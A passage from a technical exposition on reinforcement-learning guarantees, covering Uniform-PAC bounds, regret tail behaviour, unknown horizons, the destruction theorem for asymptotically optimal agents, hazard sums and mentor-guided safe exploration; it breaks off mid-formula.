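Dann and colleagues also construct a learner that meets the definition, UBEV (Upper Bounding the Expected Next State Value). It counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step h of an episode. For an action with n observations it uses the width

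φ = √((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ))/n),

with the ln ln n term set to zero for the smallest n. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step to the first. It scores each action by adding the average reward, the average score of the next states it has seen, and bonuses of φ for the reward and (H − h)φ for the future. It caps these sums at the largest values they could have. Then it plays the action with the highest score in each state and updates its counts.

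If a score is too high, the learner tries the action, collects data and lowers the score. UBEV's bonus φ depends on n but, unlike UCB's bonus, not on how long the run has lasted. An action that UBEV has stopped choosing therefore doesn't become more attractive with time, so the number of errors can be finite.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with an error above ε is, for all ε at once, at most of order

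(SAH⁴/ε²) · min(1 + εS²A, S),

apart from logarithmic factors. For ε below 1/(S²A), this is within a factor of H of the best possible.

The constants are large, however. With 5 states, 3 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the leading term in the proof is about 1.4 × 10¹¹ episodes before the logarithmic factors. Dann and colleagues' own experiments on random MDPs, some of this size, ran for only 10 million episodes. Some of the older algorithms they compared had even more cautious settings and would not have updated their policies once during those runs. To make them learn at all, Dann and colleagues cut the waiting periods a thousandfold for two and a millionfold for another, so their guarantees no longer applied. In cases like these, the theorem is more useful for comparing algorithms than for deciding how many episodes to run. The comparison did hold in practice, since UBEV learned significantly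 faster than an algorithm that differed from it essentially only in using wider, log T bounds.

Later work extends Uniform-PAC beyond small tables of states. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) sorts observations into accuracy levels and makes a separate estimate at each level. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) covers more general classes of models. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) adapts the accuracy levels to a learner that improves its policy directly, in environments with deterministic transitions.

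### Large errors late in the run

Like ordinary PAC, Uniform-PAC doesn't limit when the errors occur, so a disastrous episode can come very late in the run. Liu and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, where patients should receive better treatments as the evidence accumulates. They propose a uniform last-iterate guarantee:

P(Xₜ ≤ F(δ, t) for every t) ≥ 1 − δ,

where F falls like a power of 1/t, apart from logarithms. The best possible rate is about 1/√t, and a guarantee at that rate implies a near-optimal Uniform-PAC bound.

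Learners that permanently drop an arm once the evidence against it is strong enough achieve this rate. Optimistic learners, which choose by average plus bonus, don't. Even lil'UCB, whose bonus grows only with ln ln n, may still pull an arm that is 0.01 worse than the best after some 10⁸ pulls, while the 1/√t rate would rule this out after about 10⁴. (Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.)

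For MDPs, Liu and colleagues achieve the 1/√t rate by listing every deterministic policy and eliminating the bad ones. With 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, there are 3⁵⁰ policies, or about 7 × 10²³, so no computer could run this method in its current form. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve this rate is an open question.

### The remaining δ

Both uniform guarantees still leave a probability of up to δ that the learner never recovers. Suppose UBEV runs with δ = 5% on two arms, A and B, whose mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and A gives no reward on its first 37 pulls. A's score is then 0.497. Unless the estimates for B are also too low, B's score stays above 0.5 and the learner never pulls A again. The probability of this exact streak is about two in a quadrillion. Other streaks can have the same effect, but the total probability of failure is at most 5%.

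More data would correct the estimate. Howard and colleagues show that an average almost surely crosses their bound only finitely many times, if it crosses at all. But UBEV will never collect the data that would bring the average of A back inside the bound. Its bonus doesn't grow with time, which lets it stop pulling a bad arm but also makes its mistaken rejections permanent.

A learner that met the Uniform-PAC bound for every δ at once would converge with probability one. UBEV can't meet this condition because it needs δ as an input, but we can restart it with a smaller δ each time. Stage k runs a fresh copy with δₖ = 2^(−k) for 2^k episodes. With probability one, only finitely many stages fail, by the first Borel-Cantelli lemma. In the other stages, the number of errors above ε grows at most polynomially in k, because log(1/δₖ) is proportional to k. The stages double in length, so the fraction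 of episodes with such errors tends to zero and the average error converges to zero with probability one.

The individual errors don't converge, because each fresh copy has to learn everything again. In the two bandits where B gives a reward with probability 0.5 or 0.7, a copy has the same probability of never pulling B during a stage, because until it pulls B it sees only rewards from A. In the second bandit, never pulling B counts as a failure once the stage is long enough, so its probability is at most δₖ. The same bound therefore holds in the first bandit, where B is the worse arm, so with probability one all but finitely many stages there contain at least one pull of B.

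The staged learner with a known gap of 0.1 keeps its data, so it needs only 139 new pulls of each arm at stage k instead of 139k. But its behaviour doesn't converge either, because it never stops making exploratory pulls. UBEV would have the same problem if it kept its counts and lowered δ at each doubling. For an action it had stopped choosing, φ would then grow with the logarithm of time, as UCB's bonus does, and the learner would retry the action whether or not it had been right to reject it. Liu and colleagues had a related difficulty when they tried to run a PAC algorithm in phases with ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on. They could not find a way to use what the algorithm learned in one phase to guarantee a better policy in the next.

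No deterministic learner can avoid this dilemma. If such a learner almost surely stopped pulling B in the first bandit, then for some N it would pull B at most N times with positive probability. By the earlier argument, the same would happen with positive probability in the second bandit, where B is the better arm. A learner has to explore at random for its behaviour to converge with probability one in both bandits.

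Sukenik and Merlis turn this into a guarantee by bounding the expected number of errors above ε. If that number is finite for every ε, the first Borel-Cantelli lemma implies that the error converges to zero with probability one. Their version of Thompson sampling draws a guess for each arm from a normal distribution centred close to the arm's average, with variance 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled. It then pulls the arm with the highest guess. After 37 pulls of A without a reward, and with B's average settled near 0.5, it would still pull A about once in a thousand steps. With K arms, the algorithm's expected number of errors above ε is at most of order K³/ε².

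This guarantee gives weaker bounds in both δ and ε. Markov's inequality turns the expected count into a PAC bound, but the bound is proportional to 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). Reducing δ from 5% to one in a million multiplies it by 50,000, while log(1/δ) grows only by a factor of 4.6. If a learner is given ε in advance, its expected number of errors in a particular bandit can grow as slowly as ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks. If a learner has to work for every ε and its regret grows more slowly than any power of T, the expected number can't be of smaller order than 1/ε. These results are for bandits, and Sukenik and Merlis leave the extension to MDPs for future work.

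## What the guarantees say about a finite run

If a bandit learner converges with probability one, so does a modified version that pulls the worse arm for its first billion steps and only then starts to learn. An almost-sure convergence guarantee is therefore compatible with any behaviour over a finite run, which is all anyone can observe.

Opinions differ on how much this matters. *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024) reviews convergentism, a tradition going back to the philosopher C. S. Peirce that assesses methods of inference by whether they converge to the truth across a range of possible scenarios. *Data driven weak universal consistency* (2014) objects that convergence proved separately for each scenario gives no guarantee usable in applications. The objection is strongest in problems where the data can't reveal how close the learner is to the truth.

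### Recognising the last failure

If a learner converges with probability one, almost every run has a last error above ε. An observer can't recognise it when it happens, because whether an error is the last depends on later steps. Suppose these errors occur independently, with probability 1/n² at step n, and one occurs at step 10. The chance that it is the last is 10/11, or about 91%. If no other error follows by step 1,000, the chance of another is still about one in 1,000, and it never reaches zero however long the run continues.

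Here we know the failure probabilities, so the observer can at least state a confidence. Similarly, a summable schedule bounds how late the last failure can be. Often, though, we know only that the failure probabilities have a finite sum. The observer also may not see the failures, because a learner receives rewards but not its distance from the optimal value.

Wu and Santhanam (2020) ask in *Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees* when an observer can announce that the errors are over. Their stronger standard requires, for every η > 0, a prediction rule and a stopping rule. The stopping rule must almost surely trigger the announcement eventually, and the probability of any error afterward must be below η.

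Identifying the better of two arms with different means meets this standard. The observer pulls both arms in turn, keeps a confidence sequence for each, and announces which is better once the two intervals no longer overlap. With η = 5% and the formula of Howard and colleagues, this takes roughly 1,900 pulls of each arm if the gap between the means is 0.1 and 200,000 if it is 0.01. An observer who doesn't know the gap can't calculate the number beforehand, but can tell from the data when to stop. *Data driven weak universal consistency* proposes guarantees of this kind as a middle ground between a sample size fixed in advance and convergence at an unknown time.

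In other problems, the errors almost surely end but no such stopping rule exists. Suppose an insurer has to set a limit on each day's loss before seeing it, and fails if the loss is larger. The losses are independent whole numbers from one unknown distribution with a finite mean. If the insurer sets a limit of n on day n, it fails that day with probability P(X > n), where X is a loss drawn from the distribution. These probabilities sum to at most the mean of X, so by the first Borel-Cantelli lemma the insurer almost surely fails only finitely often.

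*Agnostic insurability of model classes* (2012) gives an argument about the class of all loss distributions that also rules out a stopping rule here. If every loss is 0, the rule must trigger the announcement that the failures are over after some number of zeros, say 1,000. Now let the loss be 2 million with probability 1/100,000 each day, and 0 otherwise. With probability 99%, the first 1,000 losses are all 0 and the rule triggers the same announcement. But a loss of 2 million almost certainly follows within the first million days, when the limit is at most a million. Higher limits don't help, because we can choose the rare loss to exceed whatever limits the insurer would set after a string of zeros.

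Wu and Santhanam restate the exact conditions for this problem. A class of distributions is tight if, for every ε, a single limit holds with probability at least 1 − ε under every distribution in the class. The insurer can fail only finitely often if and only if countably many tight classes cover all the possible distributions. A stopping rule also requires each of these classes to contain every possible distribution close enough to one of its members, so that enough data can confirm which class contains the true distribution.

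The probability η is an average over all runs, so even a valid stopping rule could be wrong every time it announces on the first day, provided that it announces that early in few enough runs. Wu and Santhanam note that requiring the same confidence given what the observer has seen is a much stronger condition.

Thomas Cover posed a more extreme problem, which is to decide from the tosses of a coin whether its probability of heads is a rational number. He found a rule that, with probability one, makes only finitely many errors for every rational probability and for all irrational ones outside a set of total length zero. The rule can work through a list of the rational numbers and test, at stage k, whether the observed frequency is extremely close to one of the first k. But some irrational numbers are so close to 1/2 that a coin with such a probability behaves almost exactly like a fair one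 over a million tosses. The number of tosses the rule needs therefore depends on the coin's unknown probability. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) describes the same problem in causal inference methods, whose error bounds depend on the quantity one wants to find out.

### Regret that grows as slowly as one likes

An almost-sure guarantee with a rate may still be uninformative if the rate holds only in the limit. Cowan and Katehakis (2018), in *Minimal-Exploration Allocation Policies*, take almost any function g that grows without limit but more slowly than n, such as √n, ln n or ln ln n. Their policy first pulls each arm once. At each later round t, it pulls the least-pulled arm if that arm has had fewer than g(t) pulls, and otherwise the arm with the highest average reward.

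They measure regret in the actual run, adding an arm's gap each time the policy pulls that arm. With probability one, this regret divided by g(n) tends to the sum of the gaps. Because g grows without bound, the policy pulls every arm infinitely often, so from some round on the best arm always has the highest average. After that, the policy pulls the other arms only when g passes another whole number. The number of pulls an average needs to settle is, in their words, "random and unknowable to the investigator".

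With g(n) = ln ln n, exploration is extraordinarily slow:

| Pull of each arm | Round by which the policy is sure to make it |
|---|---|
| 2nd | about 16 |
| 3rd | about 1,600 |
| 4th | about 530 million |
| 5th | about 5 × 10²³ |
| 6th | about 3 × 10⁶⁴ |

After a million rounds, only three pulls of each arm are certain. The function g reaches 10 after about 10^9566 rounds.

Arms A and B again have means of 0.6 and 0.5. With probability 3.2%, B yields a reward on its first pull and A yields none on its first three. In these runs A's average is 0 and B's is above 0, so the policy pulls B almost exclusively until A's fourth pull, around round 530 million. By then it has lost about 53 million units, whereas the limiting formula, 0.1 · ln ln n, gives 0.3. Even if A yielded a reward on every later pull, its average couldn't reach B's before its sixth pull.

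Cowan and Katehakis mostly advise against using these policies. For any choice of g, there is a slower-growing one that gives less regret in the limit, so no policy is best by this standard. They conclude that "asymptotic behavior by itself is little basis" for calling a policy good, and that how long the behaviour takes to appear also matters.

### The Lai-Robbins bound

A policy that needs to explore so little may seem to contradict a theorem that Lai and Robbins published in 1985. The theorem is about policies whose expected number of pulls of each worse arm grows more slowly than any power of T, in every bandit of a given family. This condition excludes a policy that always pulls A, for example, because it would do very badly wherever B is better. For policies that meet it, the expected number of pulls of a worse arm is, in the limit, at least

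ln T / d(worse arm, best arm).

Here d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence that one observation from a distribution provides against another distribution. For arms that pay 1 with probability p and q, it equals p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1−p)/(1−q)). For B against A, d is about 0.0204, so the bound is about 49 ln T. At a million pulls, the bound is 677 pulls of B, which gives an expected regret of 68 units.

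This does not contradict the Lai-Robbins bound, which limits the mean over all runs. With g = ln ln n, the 3.2% of runs described above lose nearly 100,000 units each in the first million pulls, which adds about 3,200 units to the expected regret. For longer runs, the chance that all of A's guaranteed pulls have yielded no reward falls only as a power of 1/ln T, while the loss in such a run grows in proportion to T. The expected regret is therefore at least about 0.02 · T/(ln T)^0.92. This grows faster than √T or T^0.9, so the policy doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

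So the regret grows like ln ln n in almost every run, while its mean over all runs grows almost in proportion to n. This happens because the runs recover at very different times. At any given round a few are still stuck, and they account for nearly all of the mean. Cowan and Katehakis explain that regret divided by g(n) is not uniformly integrable. A sequence of random quantities is uniformly integrable if we can choose a level high enough that values above it contribute as little as we like to the mean, for every n at once. Without this property, a sequence can converge with probability one even though its means do not converge to the mean of the limit.

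### Heavy tails behind a small mean

A low expected regret can be misleading too. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study policies that match the Lai-Robbins bound exactly, including suitable versions of Thompson sampling and of UCB. For normally distributed rewards and many other families, they prove that the probability of a regret above x is roughly 1/x, for x between any fixed power of T below 1 and a constant fraction of T. ("Roughly" means that the logarithms of the two quantities have a ratio tending to 1.)

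Such a tail is about as heavy as a logarithmic mean allows. The mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral of its tail probabilities. If P(R > x) = 1/x for x from 1 up to T, and R always lies between 1 and T, then

E[R] = 1 + ∫₁^T (1/x) dx = 1 + ln T.

At T = 1,000,000, the mean is 14.8 and the median is 2, but one run in 100,000 loses more than 100,000 units. Each tenfold range of x adds 2.3 to the mean. The mean of R² is about 2T, so the standard deviation is about 1,400.

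A high-probability bound can also hide this. In the same example, the regret is at most 20 with probability 95%, but it averages about 236 in the remaining 5% of runs. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) points out that a bound for one chosen δ describes the distribution of regret at a single point.

The heavy tail comes from bad luck with the best arm early in the run. Suppose A's rewards look as if they came from an arm with a mean m below B's. A policy that matches the Lai-Robbins bound then pulls A only about ln T / d(m, B) times. The probability that A produces such rewards over N pulls is about exp(−N · d(m, A)), so the probability of losing an amount proportional to T is about

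T^(−d(m, A)/d(m, B)).

For normal rewards with equal variances and means of 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio in the exponent is ((0.6 − m)/(0.5 − m))², which equals 1.44 for m = 0, 1.14 for m = −1 and 1.02 for m = −10. As m falls, the ratio approaches 1 and the probability approaches 1/T. The opposite mistake, overrating B for most of the run, would require the number of unusually high rewards to grow in proportion to T, and its probability falls exponentially with T.

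If each reward is either 0 or 1, an average can't fall below 0, and the ratio stops at ln(0.4)/ln(0.5), or about 1.32. Over a million pulls, the policy stops choosing A for a long time if A's first 20 rewards are all 0, which has a probability of about one in 90 million. The tail is lighter than 1/x here, but if the means were 0.51 and 0.5, the exponent would be 1.03, so the tail is heavy again when the arms are nearly tied.

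*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much larger families. Panda and Agrawal prove that the tail is no heavier than about 1/x for a version of UCB that is optimal in expectation. A 1/x tail for every pair of arms requires that the ratio of divergences can always come arbitrarily close to 1, a property Fan and Glynn call discrimination equivalence. Panda and Agrawal show that neither the family of all distributions on a bounded interval nor a family with bounded moments has this property, so lighter tails are possible for these families. They find the exact exponent when rewards can take only finitely many known values, but for the larger families the upper and lower bounds still differ.

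By the same calculation, if A's rewards are normal with twice the variance the policy assumes, early bad luck is much more likely and the exponent falls from 1 to 1/2. Expected regret then grows at least about as fast as √T instead of ln T.

Fan and Glynn prove that exploring 1 + b times as much changes the regret distribution's tail from 1/x to 1/x^(1+b) or lighter. Doubling the exploration roughly doubles the expected regret, but, ignoring constants, the chance of a regret above 100,000 falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion.

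However, as long as exploration grows only like ln T, the chance of regret proportional to T falls only like a power of T, since ln T unlucky pulls are enough to cause it. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) uses a stricter standard, calling a policy light-tailed if, for every c > 0, the chance of regret above cT falls exponentially in some power of T.

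Khodadadian and Moharrami pursue a similar aim in MDPs. Their learner's exploration bonuses grow with K^α instead of ln K, where K is the number of episodes and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α makes extreme regret less likely but raises the bound on expected regret, which grows like K^α. Their tail bound covers every level of regret, but its constants are large. For 5 states, 3 actions, 10 steps, α = 1/2, a gap of 1 and a bonus constant of 1, the bound improves on the trivial limit of 10 units per episode only after about 4 × 10¹⁰ episodes.

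### Known and unknown horizons

What a policy can achieve also depends on whether it is given the horizon n, the total number of pulls. *Robustness of anytime bandit policies* (Salomon and Audibert, 2011) compares two versions of UCB. The first uses n to give an arm with k pulls the bonus √(2 ln n / k). The second replaces ln n with ln t, where t is the current round, so it can run for any length of time. Both have expected regret of order ln n.

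For the version that knows the horizon n, the regret also stays of order ln n, except with a probability of at most order 1/n. For the version that doesn't know n, the corresponding bound on the failure probability is of order 1/(ln n)³. Ignoring constants, the bounds at a million pulls are one in a million for the first version and one in 2,600 for the second. At a trillion pulls, the second bound has fallen only to one in 21,000.

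Salomon and Audibert prove that no policy can close this gap for all bandits with rewards between 0 and 1. If a policy must work at every horizon, its probability of exceeding logarithmic regret can't fall faster than every power of 1/ln n. This holds even with only two possible bandits. Arm 2 always gives a reward of 1/2, and arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in the first bandit and 3/4 in the second.

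1. In the first bandit, arm 1 is the worse arm. A policy with logarithmic regret at every horizon has pulled it only about C ln N times by round N, for some constant C.
2. Any sequence of M rewards from arm 1 is at least 3^(−M) times as likely in the second bandit as in the first. Arm 2 pays the same in both, so it gives no information.
3. With M = C ln N, the policy therefore spends almost all of the first N rounds on arm 2 in the second bandit with probability at least about 3^(−C ln N), which equals N^(−1.1C). There, arm 2 is the worse arm.
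4. Choose N as a large enough multiple of ln n. The regret at round N is then already above the logarithmic limit for horizon n, and the probability of this is at least about (ln n)^(−1.1C).

A policy with a known horizon of a million pulls can make hundreds of exploratory pulls at the start without losing too much. If the horizon is unknown, it can't safely explore that much, because the run might end after a hundred pulls. Restarting with a doubled horizon each time doesn't solve the problem, because one of the short early stages can fail and lose more than ln n units. Uniform-PAC bounds avoid the difficulty by fixing a single δ for the whole run, whereas here the allowed failure probability has to shrink as n grows.

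A policy can overcome this obstacle if it knows the mean of the best arm, even without knowing which arm that is, because it can then tell from an arm's own rewards that the arm isn't the best one. Salomon and Audibert achieve a failure probability of order 1/n at every horizon in this case, and the same is possible for some finite classes of bandits. In general, though, even a policy that knows n can't keep its pulls of worse arms logarithmic with a failure probability that falls faster than every power of 1/n, because a logarithmic number of misleading rewards is always possible.

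Khodadadian and Moharrami find that guarantees for MDPs are similarly weaker when the learner doesn't know the number of episodes, K. For α = 1/2, if we ignore constants and the episode length, their bound on the probability of large regret falls as fast as a normal distribution's tail up to a regret of about K^(3/4) when the learner knows K, but only up to about K^(2/3) when it doesn't. For a million episodes, these levels are about 32,000 and 10,000.

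### Asking for a rate, a tail and a horizon

Someone about to run a learner therefore needs to know how fast its regret grows, how likely much larger losses are, and for what length of run both answers hold. Suppose a user plans a million pulls of A and B and will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing more than 10,000 units. Almost-sure convergence gives no bound on that chance. If the expected regret is at most 100 units, Markov's inequality shows only that the chance is at most 1%. A regret bound that holds with probability 95% still allows up to a 5% chance of such a loss.

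A learner that knows the gap is 0.1 can meet the requirement by pulling each arm 1,843 times and then committing to the one with the higher average reward. It loses 184 units while exploring, and by Hoeffding's inequality its chance of choosing the wrong arm is at most one in 10,000. Over a billion pulls, however, that chance of error could raise the expected loss by as much as 10,000 units.

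## When a mistake cannot be undone

In the examples so far, a learner that chooses badly loses some reward and carries on. If a single mistake can end the run or spoil everything after it, a guarantee that failures almost surely stop is much less reassuring, because it still allows some failures before then.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a pair of environments where a mistake cannot be undone. In one, action a pays 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that pays 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Before its first action, a learner has no evidence about which environment it is in, so in at least one of them it starts with the fatal action with probability at least 1/2. Over a million steps, its expected regret there is at least about 500,000. The learner can identify its environment after the first step, but if it took the fatal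 action, it can no longer recover.

Suppose a learner picks its first action at random and repeats it forever. It is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments. In the trap, the best value still attainable is 0, so its error is zero from the second step on. It also meets the PAC condition, because for any ε it makes at most one error larger than ε. Yet half of its runs earn nothing after the first step. Choosing between probability one and probability 1 − δ makes no difference here, because both guarantees measure error against the best value still attainable after the mistake.

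Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. They add that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore all of them, "because they might contain hidden treasure".

### The destruction theorem

Cohen and colleagues formalized this observation. They proved, roughly, that an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will almost surely destroy itself if it keeps having opportunities to do so.

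To make "keeps having opportunities" precise, they call an event accessible infinitely often if there are a policy, a type of situation, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that:

- the situation recurs infinitely often;
- whenever it occurs, following the policy for the next k steps causes the event with probability at least ε.

A program must be able to compute the policy and recognise the situation. If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible.

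The theorem also relies on an assumption about the true environment called No Heaven. With probability one, the value attained in the run must not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as those rewards don't fill nearly all of its effective horizon.

Under this assumption, every event almost surely either happens or becomes inaccessible. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation. They reason that an agent able to act in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself, so one that can't must have lost most of its other abilities too.

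Most of the proof establishes a "try everything" lemma: in any recognisable situation that recurs forever, the agent almost surely carries out every finite computable course of action infinitely often.

Consider a course of action with one step, such as stepping off a ledge that the agent keeps walking past. Suppose that, with positive probability, the agent passes the ledge infinitely often but steps off only finitely many times. Then for some n, it steps off exactly n − 1 times with positive probability. Compare the true environment with a second one that is identical until the agent steps off for the nth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The second environment is computable too, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal in both.

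In these runs the nth step never happens, so the agent sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way. But in the second environment, the best attainable value is 1 whenever the agent stands at the ledge, while under No Heaven the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap between these values doesn't tend to zero, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

The result extends to longer courses of action by induction. If the agent carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step from finishing, and the single-step argument applies to the last step.

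If destruction remains accessible, the agent follows the destructive policy for k steps infinitely often. We can pick infinitely many of these stretches that don't overlap. Each destroys the agent with probability at least ε, whatever happened before, so the probability of surviving n of them is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. With ε = 1%, the agent's chance of survival is at most about 37% after 100 stretches and 0.004% after 1,000.

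A second version covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, whose error only has to vanish on average. It requires the situations from which the agent can cause the event to take up a positive fraction of the run, not just to recur.

### How far the theorem reaches

Sublinear regret requires an agent to do about as well as was possible from the beginning, and researchers already knew that agents designed to achieve it in environments where mistakes can be undone fall into traps in other environments. Cohen and colleagues regard their result as more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. The reasoning in their proof applies to any event that remains accessible, including harm to other people as well as the agent's own destruction.

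The second possibility in the theorem's conclusion is broad, though. An event counts as inaccessible if its probability at each opportunity tends to zero, so the theorem allows an agent to survive forever in surroundings that grow steadily safer. "Incapacitated" would be a poor description of that agent, and Cohen and colleagues concede that an event may become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with incapacity. The theorem also gives no time bound, so it is compatible with any behaviour over a finite run, as are the convergence guarantees that Cohen and colleagues criticise.

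The result also depends heavily on the class of environments. The agent steps off the ledge because it has to do well even in an environment where the nth fall leads to paradise. An agent that gives such environments little weight can leave that possibility untested. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always pays 1/2. The second has a prior probability of 1/2 of paying 0 forever, and otherwise starts paying 1 at some unknown step. Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability it assigns to the action never paying rises to 102/103. With a discount of 0.9, another try is worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first action, so the agent stops exploring. If the second action would have started to pay at step 1,000, the agent gets only half of the attainable reward from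 then on. It isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues find its behaviour reasonable given their theorem.

The No Heaven assumption matters less in practice. Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents, such as Inq and BayesExp, try everything whether or not it holds.

Researchers usually respond to results of this kind by studying only environments where every mistake is reversible. In an ergodic MDP, a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability one. In an episodic problem, the environment resets, as it does for UBEV and for the learner that practises in a simulator. The theorem is not a problem in these environments because no event is fatal.

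Reversibility alone may not be enough for sublinear regret. Leike and colleagues compare two agents at step t, one that has followed the best policy from the start and one that has followed the worst. They call an environment recoverable if the difference between the values the two can still attain tends to zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment, and under some conditions on the discount, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. But suppose a bad policy can always leave the agent ten steps away from its only source of reward. With a constant discount of 0.99, the agent loses about 10% of the value by having to go back, however late in the run this happens, so the environment isn't recoverable. A discount that makes the agent more farsighted over time solves this problem, because a ten-step delay then matters less and less.

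The assumption may not hold where people want to use the agent. Kosoy's examples are surgery, rescue work and spacecraft control, where a simulator may leave out details that matter. Cohen and colleagues point out that an algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse with other noise, but one designed for reversible mistakes can fail completely when a mistake is irreversible.

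### The arithmetic of hazards

Let the hazard hₜ be the probability of disaster at step t, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving T steps is then

(1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − h_T).

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes this product the learner's objective. Each factor is conditional on survival so far, so the dangers at different steps need not be independent.

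Let S be the sum of all the hazards, each of which is below 1. The union bound and the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) give

1 − S ≤ P(survive forever) ≤ e^(−S).

If the sum S of the hazards is infinite, ruin is certain. If S is finite, the agent has a positive probability of surviving forever. The hazards after some step add up to less than 1/2, so an agent that reaches that step survives forever with probability above 1/2. It reaches that step with positive probability because only finitely many steps come before it.

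| Hazard at step t | Sum | Survives step 1 | Survives a million steps | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−t) | 1 | 50% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| 0.01/t² | 0.0164 | 99% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 0.01/t | infinite | 99% | 86.6% | 0% |

The first row uses the schedule 2^(−k), which is enough to prove convergence with the first Borel-Cantelli lemma. If each failure were fatal, however, this schedule would allow half of all runs to end at the first stage. A safety target requires the sum S to be small as well as finite. For a 99% chance of surviving forever, S can be at most about 0.01005. Starting the same schedule at 2^(−8) instead of 2^(−1) reduces S to 1/128, or about 0.0078, which is below that limit.

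Over a million steps, the agent in the third row is three times as likely to survive as the one in the first, even though it will eventually fail with probability one. Its chance of survival falls to one half only after about 7 × 10²⁹ steps, so it is the better choice for a run of realistic length.

The third row also describes ordinary exploration. Suppose an agent tries a risky action with probability 1/t at step t, and the action is fatal 1% of the time. Its hazard at step t is then 0.01/t. To be sure of trying the action infinitely often, the agent needs exploration probabilities that sum to infinity, but to have any chance of surviving forever, it needs hazards that have a finite sum. If every try carries at least some fixed positive risk of death, the hazards sum to infinity whenever the exploration probabilities do, so the agent cannot meet both conditions.

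An agent can be almost certain to fail even if its average hazard tends to zero, as a sublinear regret bound would ensure. If the hazard at step t is 1/(2√t), the average over a million steps is about one in a thousand, but the hazards add up to about 1,000 and the chance of survival is around e^(−1000). Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total excess risk over the run to tend to zero as the planned run gets longer.

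The hazards can have a small total only if they are small from the first step, before the agent has learned anything by trial and error. The agent therefore needs knowledge from another source.

### Letting a mentor explore

A mentor can supply that knowledge by choosing some of the actions. Cohen and colleagues' Mentee and Kosoy's delegative agent both work this way, as do the agents in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). Their guarantees differ in the target value, the assumptions about the mentor and the kind of probability used.

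| Agent | Target value | Assumption about the mentor | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | the mentor's value from the agent's own history | its policy is in a known countable class | probability one for reward, none for overall safety |
| Pessimistic agent | the mentor's value from the agent's own history | its policy is in a known countable class, and it doesn't cause the disaster itself | probability one for reward, 1 − δ for never being first to cause a given event |
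| Delegative agent | the optimal value from the start of the run | it never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally | expected regret for a chosen discount |
| Asking for help | the mentor's total reward from the same starting state | its policy is learnable and carries over to similar states | expected regret for a chosen run length |

Mentee never explores on its own. It defers to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and otherwise maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. The probability of deferring tends to zero with probability one, by the same argument as for Inq. If the discount has a bounded horizon, the agent's value ends up at least as high as the mentor's.

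Both values start from Mentee's own history, so a Mentee that has fallen into a trap still counts as matching its mentor, who couldn't get out either. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that when Mentee acts for itself, it may destroy itself by taking an untried action because of a false belief about it.

An approximate version of Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor was ideal in one respect, since it always avoided the traps, but it otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

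### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter's agent closes part of the gap that Mentee leaves. It keeps the most probable environments, adding them in order until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. Then it finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. It defers to the mentor if that value is 0, or at random when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

Let E be any event the designers would want to avoid, such as a particular disaster. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a copy of μ in which every reward after E is zero. Until E happens, the two environments fit the data equally well, so the posterior probability of μ_E stays a constant multiple c_E of that of μ. If the posterior probability of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent must include μ_E among the environments it considers. Any policy that causes E at once then has a worst-case value of 0,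 so the agent either chooses another policy or defers.

The agent is therefore safe as long as the posterior of μ never falls too low. The inverse of that posterior behaves like the gambler's capital in Ville's inequality, since its expected value never rises in the true environment. So the probability that the posterior ever falls to 1/c of its starting value w(μ) is at most 1/c. Choosing c to match β gives the result: with probability at least

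1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

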